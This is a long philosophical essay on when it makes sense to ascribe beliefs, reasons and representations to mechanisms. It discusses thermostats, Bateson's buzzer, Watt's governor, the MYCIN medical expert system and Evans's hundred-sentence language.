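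An animal looking for food usually meets this condition. It may run, climb, dig or keep still, and many different sights, smells and sounds may set it off. "It does what it thinks will get it food" groups these episodes together, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers exactly the same group. The description also lets us predict, for example, that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to be pursuing a goal too. But Bennett expects that we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we learned that a simple mechanism linked the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue.

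Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it matters only whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still have beliefs about them. Bennett's answer depends on what triggers the creature's movement. If it always makes the same movement in response to the same kind of stimulus, he sees no strong reason to credit it with beliefs. If it makes the same movement in response to many kinds of evidence that a fly is near, it does seem to have beliefs, but then no single mechanistic generalisation covers its behaviour, so it meets the unity condition.

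Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that Dennett often relies on something like the unity condition without officially accepting it. The stockbroker is a good example, since the intentional description is worth having because there are many ways to order shares. The improved thermostat would probably also satisfy Bennett, because it has several sources of evidence that the room is cold and several ways of warming it. Bennett and Dennett therefore disagree more about whether to use the word "belief" for the least interesting machines than about which machines are interesting.

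The unity condition is a matter of degree, and meeting it weakly can be fairly easy. Suppose an owner wires a push button in parallel with the strip so that anyone shivering can start the furnace by hand. The device now has two mechanisms, and "it runs the furnace when it has evidence that somebody is cold" covers both. Bennett could call this a very weak case, but adding more buttons and sensors, each with its own wire to the furnace, would make it stronger without adding any step at which the device combines the evidence. So meeting the condition doesn't show that a system reasons internally.

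### One thermostat or many

McCarthy and Bennett both count mechanisms, but McCarthy counts them across devices and Bennett within one device. Suppose one house has a thermostat with a straight bimetallic strip, another has one with a coil that tilts a mercury switch, and a third has one with a thermistor. McCarthy finds three mechanisms and one set of beliefs, and concludes that the beliefs are the more constant feature. Bennett looks at each thermostat separately, finds a single generalisation that covers everything it does, and denies that any of the three has beliefs. Both counts are correct, and McCarthy's is useful to someone writing a manual for all thermostats, but it does not answer Bennett's question of whether any particular thermostat has beliefs.

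Even if we accept McCarthy's way of counting, the variety of thermostats is a reason to prefer an abstract description to a physical one, but not to prefer beliefs to a rule about a switch. Bennett's sentence about 66 and 70 degrees does not mention brass, mercury or thermistors, so it applies to all three houses just as the beliefs do. Replacing the two numbers with "a little below the set point" and "a little above it" extends it to every simple thermostat. Any sufficiently abstract description therefore varies less than the mechanisms do, including one that mentions only temperatures and switches.

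McCarthy gave a better example, the large shared computers of his time. When such a computer failed to run somebody's program, the operator could ask whether it believed that the user had run out of credit or that the program needed something unavailable, and could often check without knowing much about how the computer worked. According to McCarthy, the programmer who wrote the system might be able to restate these beliefs as facts about its memory, but most users could not. Bennett accepts intentional explanations from people who don't know the mechanism, but he thinks it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if ignorance were the best justification for such explanations.

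### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that McCarthy's use of the word "belief" made it meaningless. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being told it had three. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from facts such as "people have beliefs and thermostats do not", so any theory that denies them is false. If a thermostat had beliefs in the same sense as people do, a telephone or a liver might have them too, and the theory could no longer distinguish minds from anything else. Searle also pointed out that people's beliefs can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, qualities that are hard to imagine in a thermostat's belief that the room is too hot.

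In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never said all machines have beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one thing in it, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the number system worse for the collections where numbers are useful. In his 1983 draft, the thermostat corresponds to 1 and a stone to 0.

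Searle's argument partly assumes what it needs to prove, since whether thermostats have beliefs is the question in dispute. But he was right to worry about where the ascriptions stop. McCarthy says that light switches do not have beliefs, yet we could credit a switch with one of two beliefs, that somebody wants light or that nobody does, and with the goal of doing what people want. These beliefs would be consistent, would arise from what happens to the switch and would lead to the appropriate action. They seem to meet McCarthy's 1979 criteria about as well as the thermostat's do. The light switch is excluded because nobody finds the description useful, but usefulness depends on what people already know, and a child might find it helpful.

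### Why the strip controls the furnace

Fred Dretske tried to give meaning a causal role. His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that an effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is what makes that trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program are the reason it moves the cursor rather than, say, changing the volume. Philosophy by the Way (2013) applies the distinction to the thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the furnace, and the wiring, or the electrician who installed it, is the structuring cause of the furnace starting rather than the garage door opening.

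The circuit closes because of where the tip of the strip is, whatever put it there. But engineers connected a bimetallic strip to the switch because its curve indicates the temperature. If it didn't, they would have used something else. So what the curve indicates can help to explain why the strip controls the furnace, even though it has no additional effect on whether the circuit closes on a particular occasion.

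In a thermostat, this explanation depends on people's beliefs. An engineer who wrongly believed that a plain brass strip curves as it cools might connect one to a switch for the same reason, so the immediate cause of the wiring is her belief, whether or not it is true. Its truth matters later, when customers return the brass thermostats and keep the bimetallic ones. Dretske was more interested in animals that learn, which have no engineer. If an inner state comes to control a movement because it indicated food in the animal's past, then what the state indicates helps to explain the animal's behaviour without depending on anyone else's beliefs. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so its structuring causes lie with the people who designed and installed it.

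### Reasons and causes

If those people had reasons for what they did, it matters how reasons explain actions. In *Intention* (section 42), Anscombe holds that the practical syllogism shows an order in an action, such as the pumping in her example, and does not report mental events that come before it. If an owner is asked why she is turning a dial, she might answer that she is setting the thermostat, and then that she wants the room warm. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the book, notes that such answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning, which runs from the end to the means.

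Anscombe also compares a shopper who has a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. According to Thompson, if the list and the basket do not match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. A thermostat has a simple version of both relations. When the strip's curve does not match the room's temperature, the curve changes, as the detective's list does. When the room's temperature does not match the set point, the furnace changes the temperature, as the shopper changes his basket. This is probably the best reason to see something like a belief and a goal in a thermostat. But the shopper can say why he wants what is on his list, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to a reason for wanting 20 °C.

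In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), which *Functional Explanations* (2014) calls a "seminal paper", Davidson replied to philosophers who separated reasons from causes. He argued that a reason explains an action only if it is also a cause of that action. Suppose a man pumps water for a living and also thinks that pumping is good exercise. Either reason would make sense of his pumping, but he may be doing it only for the money. For Davidson, the money is then the reason he acts on, because wanting it causes him to pump. This is close to Quine's distinction between fitting and guiding, since both reasons fit the pumping but only one guides it. One could test this by stopping his pay and seeing whether he still pumps.

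A defender of Anscombe can answer that being a cause does not make something a reason. She describes someone who knocked a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows that this caused the accident, but it was not his reason for knocking over the cup, because he had none. Davidson can accept this, since he requires a reason to make sense of the action as well as to cause it. *Explaining Actions* (Grigore, 2022) discusses the philosopher Arthur Collins's attempt to explain actions without making desires central. Collins proposes that an action compensates for something the agent perceives as lacking, much as a thermostat or a helmsman makes corrections. But the pumping could compensate for a lack of money or a lack of exercise, so we would still need a way to tell which purpose the man is acting on.

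Davidson's requirement favours treating the syllogism as the owner's rather than the thermostat's. Her wish for a warm room caused her to turn the dial, and if she had wanted 22 °C instead of 20, the contact would now be closer to the strip. Her reason therefore helps explain the setting, even though the thermostat has no reasons. Her neighbour may have an identical thermostat at the same setting for a different reason, such as growing orchids.

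## The buzzer and the steam-engine governor: descriptions that leave out time

The thermostat's syllogism goes from a cold room to a running furnace. It leaves out that the furnace starts after the room gets cold, and that the room may then need an hour to warm up. This omission seems harmless because most people supply the order of events themselves, but the anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued in *Mind and Nature* (1979) that for some devices, leaving out time turns a correct description into a contradiction.

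### Bateson's buzzer

Bateson's example is an ordinary electric buzzer. Current flows through an electromagnet and through a contact, where a springy metal arm called the armature rests against an electrode. The current turns on the magnet, which pulls the armature away from the electrode. This breaks the circuit, so the magnet loses its pull, and the armature springs back and touches the electrode again. Bateson spells out the cycle in four statements, which amount to these:

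1. If there is contact, the magnet is on.
2. If the magnet is on, there is no contact.
3. If there is no contact, the magnet is off.
4. If the magnet is off, there is contact.

Bateson has no objection to the list as long as each "if" describes a cause and its effect. But if we read each "if" as the "if" of logic, the first two statements imply that if there is contact, there is no contact, or as he puts it, "If P, then not P."

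This is not yet a contradiction, because in standard logic "if P, then not P" implies only that P is false. It would be true of a buzzer whose armature had jammed away from the electrode. But the third and fourth statements imply that if there is no contact, there is contact, which can only be true if there is contact. Together, the four statements require the armature both to touch the electrode and not to touch it.

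The buzzer has four possible states, since there is either contact or no contact and the magnet is either on or off. Each state makes exactly one of the four statements false, and the false statement describes what happens next. When there is contact and the magnet is on, for example, the second statement is false because the contact hasn't broken yet. Once it breaks, the magnet is still on without any contact, so the third statement is false until the magnet loses its pull. The buzzer keeps cycling through these states, and the four statements are never all true at once.

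Bateson explains that the "if" of causes contains time, unlike the "if" of logic. If the three sides of one triangle equal the three sides of another, the triangles are equal, and neither fact comes before the other. If the temperature falls below 0 °C, water begins to freeze, and the freezing comes after the fall in temperature. He concludes that logic is an incomplete model of cause and effect.

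### Adding times to the propositions

We can remove the contradiction by stating when each proposition is true. Suppose we divide time into short steps. The magnet is on at one step if there was contact at the step before, and off if there wasn't. There is contact at one step if the magnet was off at the step before, and none if it was on. Starting with contact and the magnet on, these two rules give:

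| Step | Contact | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | On |
| 3 | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | Off |
| 5 | Yes | On |

Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the cycle repeats. If each step is long enough to cover both the magnet's response and the armature's movement, contact at one step means no contact at the next. This is not a contradiction, because the two states occur at different times.

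Weinberger (2025) makes a similar point in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* with a bath that has the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water is flowing out faster a minute later. But as the water level falls, so does the pressure at the drain, and after ten minutes the outflow matches the tap again. So "widening the drain changes the outflow" is true after one minute but false after ten.

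Bateson said that logic cannot simulate all sequences of cause and effect. If he meant the buzzer to show this, he went too far, because the propositions in the table obey ordinary logic. His argument works only against propositions that have no times attached.

The repaired description still leaves out how fast the device buzzes. It gives the order of the steps but not their duration, so the table is equally true of a buzzer that sounds fifty times a second and one that clicks once a minute. In a real buzzer the rate depends largely on the armature and the spring, since a heavier armature moves more slowly and a stiffer spring brings it back sooner. If each step took 5 milliseconds, the four-step cycle would take 20, which is fifty cycles a second. But finding the duration of a step requires measuring the buzzer or calculating from the properties of its parts. *The Place of Time in Cognition*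 (2020) discusses a general form of this complaint, in which critics object that theories that treat thinking as a series of operations on symbols need extra assumptions about timing before they imply anything about how a mental process unfolds.

The table also treats contact as either present or absent. If a repairer fits a spring too stiff for the magnet to overcome, the armature stays against the electrode and the buzzer is silent, but nobody could use the table to work out how stiff the spring has to be for this to happen. An equation for the forces on the armature could predict both how fast the buzzer vibrates and when it fails, because it would include the armature's mass, the spring's stiffness and the magnet's pull. Such an equation is as formal as a syllogism, so the buzzer is evidence against describing causes in timeless logic, but not against describing them formally.

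### A thermostat that depends on its past

The thermostat's syllogism has the same problem as the buzzer's if we ignore time. If the room is cold, the furnace runs; if the furnace runs, the room is warm; so if the room is cold, it is warm. Nobody is likely to make this mistake, because everyone knows heating takes time. But a thermostat that started and stopped the furnace at the same temperature could behave like a slow buzzer, switching every time the air around it warmed or cooled by a fraction of a degree.

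Real thermostats avoid this by having a range in which they leave the heat as it was. In Bennett's example the switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. Suppose that the switch is open at six in the morning and that someone writes down the temperature every hour:

| Time | Temperature | What has happened | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 71 °F | The room is still warm from the night before | Open |
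| 7:00 | 67 °F | The room has cooled | Open |
| 8:00 | 68 °F | The sun has come out | Open |
| 9:00 | 66 °F | Clouds have covered the sun | Closed |
| 10:00 | 68 °F | The furnace has warmed the room | Closed |
| 11:00 | 67 °F | Someone has opened a window | Closed |
| 12:00 | 70 °F | The window is shut and the room has warmed | Open |
| 13:00 | 68 °F | The room has cooled | Open |

The switch's position depends on whether the room last reached 66 or 70 °F. The present temperature alone doesn't determine whether the furnace runs, because the room is at 68 °F three times, and the switch is open at eight, closed at ten and open again at one. Knowing whether the room is warming or cooling wouldn't be enough either, because the temperature has risen to 68 °F at both eight and ten, but the furnace is running only at ten.

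A correct rule needs a memory term, meaning a term for the switch's own earlier state:

- At 66 °F or below, close the switch.
- At 70 °F or above, open it.
- In between, leave it as it was.

The syllogism has no such term, and at 68 °F its premises are the same whether the switch is open or closed. McCarthy's three beliefs have the same gap, since the room is OK at 68 °F in either case. One could fill it by adding a premise that the furnace is already running and a reason to let it run, such as that frequent switching wears it out. The description would still be logical, but it would now include what the device had been doing.

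The memory can be a simple part. Many bimetallic thermostats have a small magnet beside the contact that pulls in the tip of the strip over the last part of its travel and holds it until the strip has straightened enough to pull free. At 68 °F the tip may be held or free, depending on the room's earlier temperature. If someone pushes it against the contact at 68 °F, it stays there, and the furnace runs until the room reaches 70 °F. An electronic thermostat can use one stored digit instead of the magnet.

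Memory terms are common in descriptions of things that change over time. To predict the depth of Weinberger's bath a minute from now, one needs both its present depth and how fast the water is rising. At 2 cm a minute, a depth of 20 cm becomes 22 cm, and a depth of 10 cm becomes 12 cm.

### Two governors for a steam engine

A thermostat's switch has only two positions, so it is easy to describe in steps. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has parts that move continuously. The philosopher Tim van Gelder discussed it in a 1995 paper, *What might cognition be, if not computation?*, as a model of how a mind might work without computing anything.

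Suppose a steam engine drives several looms by means of a heavy flywheel. The looms need a steady speed, but starting another loom slows the engine down unless it gets more steam. Weinberger mentions that a worker could adjust the steam valve by hand but might not react quickly enough. Van Gelder imagined an automatic governor designed by splitting the job into tasks. William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), quotes its algorithm, which goes roughly as follows:

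1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

Each cycle of this loop closely resembles a practical syllogism. The engine should run at a certain speed; it is running more slowly; more steam would speed it up; so the valve should open.

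Watt's governor has no such steps. A vertical spindle turns at a rate proportional to the flywheel's speed, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from it. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. The valve is closing and the engine is responding while the arms are still rising, so no measurement of the speed is completed before the valve starts to move.

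Weinberger gives the equation for the arms, which treats them as a spinning pendulum:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing. The engine's speed is ω, and n relates it to the speed of the spindle. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity (g) on arms of length l, and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging back and forth for ever.

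If the speed is constant, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel. For arms 30 cm long, this angle is about 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 47 degrees when it turns 66 times a minute. A 10% increase in speed therefore raises the arms by 13 degrees, which is enough to work a valve.

In a running engine, however, the speed does not stay constant while the arms settle. It changes whenever the turning force from the steam differs from the resistance of the looms, and the amount of steam depends on the angle of the arms. The equation for the angle includes the speed, and the equation for the speed depends on the angle, so predicting either requires working out both together. Van Gelder described the two as "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior".

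In Quine's terms, the four-step algorithm does not guide Watt's governor, and it does not quite fit the governor's behaviour either. Suppose the engine is running steadily with four looms and someone starts a fifth. The engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens, letting in more steam. If the engine returned to exactly its old speed, the arms would return to their old angle and the valve to its old opening, which let in only enough steam for four looms. So the engine has to settle at a slightly lower speed. The four-step governor would measure a discrepancy at that speed and keep moving the valve until the discrepancy was gone.

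Weinberger points out that textbooks routinely describe Watt's governor as keeping the engine at a constant speed, although the standard equations imply that the speed depends on the load. The dependence is weak, so the usual description is nearly right. But he argues that the governor's function is better described as matching the steam supply to the work the engine has to do. According to Weinberger, engineers did not develop controllers that could hold a quantity at a chosen value, as cruise control does with a car's speed, until the 1920s.

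### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

Van Gelder also concluded that nothing in Watt's governor represents anything. He thought it misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

Bechtel disagrees. On his account, a representation stands in for something else and needs a user, another part of the system that relies on it to do its own job. In the governor, the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed, and the valve is the user. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms, which turn the speed into a position that a linkage can pass on to the valve.

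Van Gelder argued, among other things, that the angle of the arms doesn't correlate properly with the engine's speed. The arms take time to move, so their angle lags behind the speed unless the engine is running steadily, and it moves the valve even while it lags. Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that gives only false alarms because no leak ever happens. Its alarms still represent leaks, since detecting leaks is what the instrument is for. An arm angle that is slightly out of date seems a much milder error.

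Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the two-way relation between angle and speed is too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel answers that a thing can stand in for something it also helps to change. This seems right. When a driver slows down because the speedometer shows 80, the reading leads to a change in the car's speed, but it was still a reading of that speed.

The remaining argument is that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation of the governor. Van Gelder observed that standard explanations never mention representations. Bechtel thinks they rely on the idea without using the word, because anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start by pointing out that the arms register the engine's speed. The dispute depends largely on what the explanation is supposed to cover. The equations are enough to predict how the angle and the speed will change,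 but an explanation of why Watt put arms on the spindle has to mention that their angle varies with the speed and that the valve depends on the angle. Van Gelder could accept both facts and still refuse to call the angle a representation. Both philosophers would expect the valve to close if someone held the arms up by hand while the engine ran slowly, so that experiment wouldn't settle the matter.

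Bechtel's definition of representation is broad enough that the floating ball in a toilet cistern also represents the water level. He accepts that the governor's representation is "very low-level" and quite unlike a sentence, so it is also very different from a premise in an argument. He does not claim that Watt's governor goes through van Gelder's four steps. He divides it into the engine, the spindle with its arms, and the valve with its linkage, each working on different physical principles, and argues that a mechanism can have distinct parts that do not operate one after another. He compares it to fermentation, which biochemists often draw as a chain of reactions, although some reactions produce substances that others in the chain use up.

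Even if the arm angle represents the actual speed, nothing in the governor represents the desired speed, and no part compares the two. The governor has no stored number that an engineer could change to make the engine run faster, but she could shorten the arms, so that they hang lower at any given speed and let in more steam.

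## The medical program MYCIN: rules that are also the mechanism

Unlike Watt's governor, the medical program MYCIN consists largely of rules, which a programmer could read, edit or delete one at a time. Researchers at Stanford University began developing it in 1972. It advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. A doctor typed answers to several dozen questions about a patient, and the program then printed a list of bacteria that might be responsible and recommended a drug and a dose.

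In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe describes a version of MYCIN with 200 rules; by 1978 it had almost 500. Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. RULE036, which van Melle quotes in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, concludes with a certainty factor of 0.6 that an organism is Bacteroides if it is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows only without oxygen. Certainty factors run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), and medical experts chose the factor for each rule. McCarthy hoped to count stored sentences like these as a program's beliefs.

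### A consultation that uses three rules

Part of a consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, concerns an organism that a laboratory grew from a patient's blood. The program's goal at this point is to identify the organism. It has a list of the rules that can do so, and it works backwards from them to the facts they need:

1. RULE003 applies if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism resembles a known member of its category. The program has no category for the organism yet, so finding one becomes the new goal.
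2. RULE037 can supply a category. It concludes that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli, if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. Its certainty factor is 0.8.
3. The program already has the stain and the shape. RULE027 has concluded, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism can grow with or without oxygen.
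4. No rule can work out where the patient caught the infection, so the program prints a question about it for the doctor.

Suppose she answers that the patient did not catch it in hospital, and that the stain and shape are certain too. The four conditions of RULE037 then have certainties of 1, 1, 0.8 and 1. The program takes the lowest, 0.8, as the certainty of all four together and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which is also 0.8. It records the result, 0.64, as the certainty that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. It then returns to RULE003, which suggests each member of that family that matches the organism.

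RULE003 may suggest several bacteria, and other rules can favour one of them. RULE156, for example, supports E. coli with a factor of 0.6 if a Gram-negative rod in the blood came from the urinary tract and the patient meets two further conditions. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is

X + Y(1 − X)

If E. coli already has a certainty of 0.5, RULE156 can raise it to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.8. The new evidence closes 60% of the gap between 0.5 and 1. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same answer.

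Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. The first version of MYCIN added up the support for a conclusion and subtracted the total opposition. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how eight or nine favourable rules might raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, and a single unfavourable rule at −0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. Since the program ignored anything at 0.2 or below, one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977 the program divided the sum of two opposing certainties by one minus the smaller of their absolute values. In this example that gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

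These numbers are not probabilities. One answer that van Melle reproduces lists an organism as E. coli (0.74), Bacteroides (0.7) and several other bacteria. The organism can be only one of these, so probabilities could not add up to more than 1, but the first two numbers alone add up to 1.44.

### Deleting a rule

In MYCIN, unlike in the thermostat, each premise has a counterpart in the program. MYCIN stores the general premise, that organisms with certain features probably belong to a certain family, as RULE037, separately from its other rules. The facts about this organism are entries in the patient's record, and the program adds the conclusion as another entry after reading the rule. In Quine's terms, the rules guide MYCIN's behaviour as well as fit it.

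A programmer can test this by deleting RULE156 and changing nothing else. In the example above, the certainty of E. coli then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If she instead keeps the rule but lowers its factor from 0.6 to 0.3, the certainty falls to 0.65. A patient with a round bacterium gets the same advice as before, because RULE156 never applied to round bacteria. She can predict all these results from the rule and the formula.

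Van Melle wrote that programmers could add, delete or modify individual rules without drastically affecting the program's overall performance. But the rules depend on one another. If deleting a rule lowers the certainty of a conclusion from 0.64 to 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2, rules that require that conclusion stop applying. The programmer can predict this too, but only by following the chain of rules.

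The order of the conditions also matters. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses a meningitis rule that requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The program checks conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails, so it never prints a question about whether a five-year-old is an alcoholic. If a programmer swapped the two conditions, the rule would be logically the same, because "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", but the program might print that question. As with the buzzer, a logical description that ignores time leaves out part of what the device does.

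### The WHY and HOW commands

When MYCIN displayed the question of whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program then printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, followed by RULE037 in English, with the conditions it had already established listed separately from the one it had not. Typing WHY again brought up RULE003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The doctor could use HOW to trace a conclusion back to its basis. For the organism's need for oxygen, the program cited RULE027, and for the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

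Doctors could also ask why the program had rejected a possibility. In one of van Melle's examples, the program's explanation is that RULE033 could have identified an organism as streptococcus, but the rule applies only to round organisms and this one was not round. This explanation answers one of Woodward's what-if questions, because it names a fact that would have had to be different for the rule to apply.

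The printed rules are faithful because the explanation routines translate them from the same code that the program runs. Each rule is written in the programming language LISP, and the routines use templates to turn it into English. For instance, the condition (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) becomes "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A language model's written reasoning has no such built-in connection to the process that produces its answer.

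This connection does not extend to the whole program. According to Scott and colleagues, the explanation routines did not read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selects and applies rules. Programmers had built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, WHY might have given the wrong reason for a question. At first, the routines also could not explain the procedure for choosing a drug, because it was ordinary LISP code. *Explanation as a Topic* reports that Clancey worked on moving this procedure into rules so that the program could explain it.

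Even a faithful printout could mislead a doctor about what the numbers meant. The translation routine prints any factor of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence". But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that most factors combine how likely a conclusion is with how harmful it would be to miss. In burned patients, for example, the experts gave extra weight to Pseudomonas because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who took that weight as a measure of evidence alone would overestimate how likely her patient was to have Pseudomonas.

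### The tetracycline rule

Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the WHY and HOW explanations could help a student. His main example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that this rule had puzzled him since 1975. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

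The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. This information isn't in the program, so a doctor who types WHY can see the rule and the goal it serves, but not the medical reason for the rule, even if she types WHY repeatedly.

MYCIN goes straight from the patient's age to the advice, so the printout omits no step that the program took. If a programmer had added a sentence about the drug's effect on teeth, it would have been true of the drug but would have misdescribed how the program reached its conclusion.

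Clancey found that doctors often cannot justify the rules they follow either, or can do so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps behind a rule are usually the same from one patient to the next, so doctors rarely need to go through them. The steps matter in unusual cases, because the rule alone gives no basis for making an exception. A doctor who knows that tetracycline is avoided in children because it discolours their teeth may still prescribe it for a child whose infection could be fatal, since death is much worse than discoloured teeth.

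He found a similar gap in the order of MYCIN's questions. The program considers whether a patient is an alcoholic before it considers steroids because somebody entered the rule about alcoholism first. A student who tried to learn a method of diagnosis from that sequence would instead learn the order in which people entered the rules.

In Marr's terms, the rules and the formulas for combining certainties belong to the algorithmic level, and the WHY and HOW commands describe much of that level accurately. The reason for the tetracycline rule belongs to the "why" of the computational level. It concerns children's teeth and what people want for their children, just as the reason for a cash register to add concerns what shoppers expect. An account can therefore accurately describe every step a program takes without explaining why those are the right steps.

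Programmers could add such reasons to the program, but it would take a lot of work. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what they had meant. The explanations also have no natural stopping point, since explaining the effect on teeth leads to how the drug binds to them, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. A reason can also be helpful without being true. Medical students have long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose, an explanation that biologists have since discredited. A programmer can check a printed rule against the running code, but someone must also check a justification against medical knowledge.

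### The electronics underneath

The mechanism also has levels below the rules. Software that runs LISP carries out each rule, and that software depends on the computer's transistors. An explanation can usually leave these levels out without harm, because engineers design computers so that a program gives the same results despite small differences in voltage, temperature or manufacture. A different computer that ran the same program correctly would give the same advice, though perhaps sooner.

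The electronics matter when they fail to do what the program specifies. Suppose a faulty circuit multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and gets 0.16. The program would then ignore the Enterobacteriaceae, although RULE037 was correct and had applied. A doctor could discover the error by checking the multiplication, but she would need an engineer to find the cause. A fault in the computer's memory could be harder to notice. If it changed the factor stored in RULE037 from 0.8 to 0.2, the program would again get 0.16, this time by multiplying correctly. WHY would print the rule as stored, with the factor 0.2, although the experts had written 0.8.

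## A language of a hundred sentences: two inner structures behind the same behaviour

A programmer can print MYCIN's rules, or delete one to see what changes, but nobody can print the rules in a person's head. It is therefore less clear what it means to say that a speaker follows one set of rules for a language rather than another that gives the same results. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, approached this problem through an imaginary language with only a hundred sentences.

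The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and every sentence joins one predicate to one name. If a is a name for John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. One theory of the language is simply a list of a hundred entries, one for each sentence. The other theory has an entry for each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them, and it derives the meaning of Fa in steps:

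1. The name a refers to John.
2. F is true of something if and only if that thing is bald.
3. A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.
4. So Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

Philosophers call a theory of this second kind compositional. It has 21 axioms, or starting assumptions, and gives every sentence the same meaning as the list does. Asking a speaker what the sentences mean therefore cannot show which theory describes what goes on inside her. A person could memorise a hundred sentences, whereas nobody could have learned English as a list, because the number of English sentences has no limit.

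### Quine's challenge and Chomsky's reply

Evans was writing about meaning, but philosophers and linguists were already arguing about a similar problem in grammar, which Quine had illustrated with his Danish schoolboys. Quine accepted that native speakers must have some habit of building sentences from parts, because they have not learned each sentence separately. But he objected to the further claim that they unconsciously use one particular grammar when another allows exactly the same sentences.

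Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. We could ask native speakers which division is the real one, but Quine pointed out that we don't understand the question ourselves until we have a test for it. He did not rule out finding one. It would have to involve something that speakers do besides judging whether sentences are grammatical, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and not others. For example, English speakers accept "Mary likes Ben, and so does Ann", in which "does" stands for "likes Ben". This is some evidence that "likes Ben" is a unit and "Mary likes" is not. (They also accept "Mary likes, but Ann hates, Ben", which seems to point the other way, so one such test may not settle much.)

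Chomsky replied that the problem is an ordinary scientific one. In physics too, observations can fit more than one theory, and physicists look for more evidence. Linguists can do the same, using more than judgments about sentences. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, he describes the inborn capacity for language as a mapping from what a child hears to the state the child ends up in. If all children share this capacity, facts about Japanese can count against a grammar of English, because a grammar that the capacity could never produce is wrong even if it allows all the right sentences.

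The argument has continued for decades. Slezak (2007), who sides with Chomsky, finds the same objection in Quine, Stephen Stich, John Searle and Michael Devitt. Stainton (2025), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, still treats the proper evidence for linguistics as one of the subject's two central questions.

### One inner state for each word

Evans held that a speaker tacitly knows the compositional theory if she has a separate disposition for each word. For the name "a", for instance, she is disposed to judge that a sentence joining "a" to a predicate she understands is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes. But someone who had memorised the list would make the same judgements. Evans therefore required each disposition to be an actual state of the speaker that causes the judgements.

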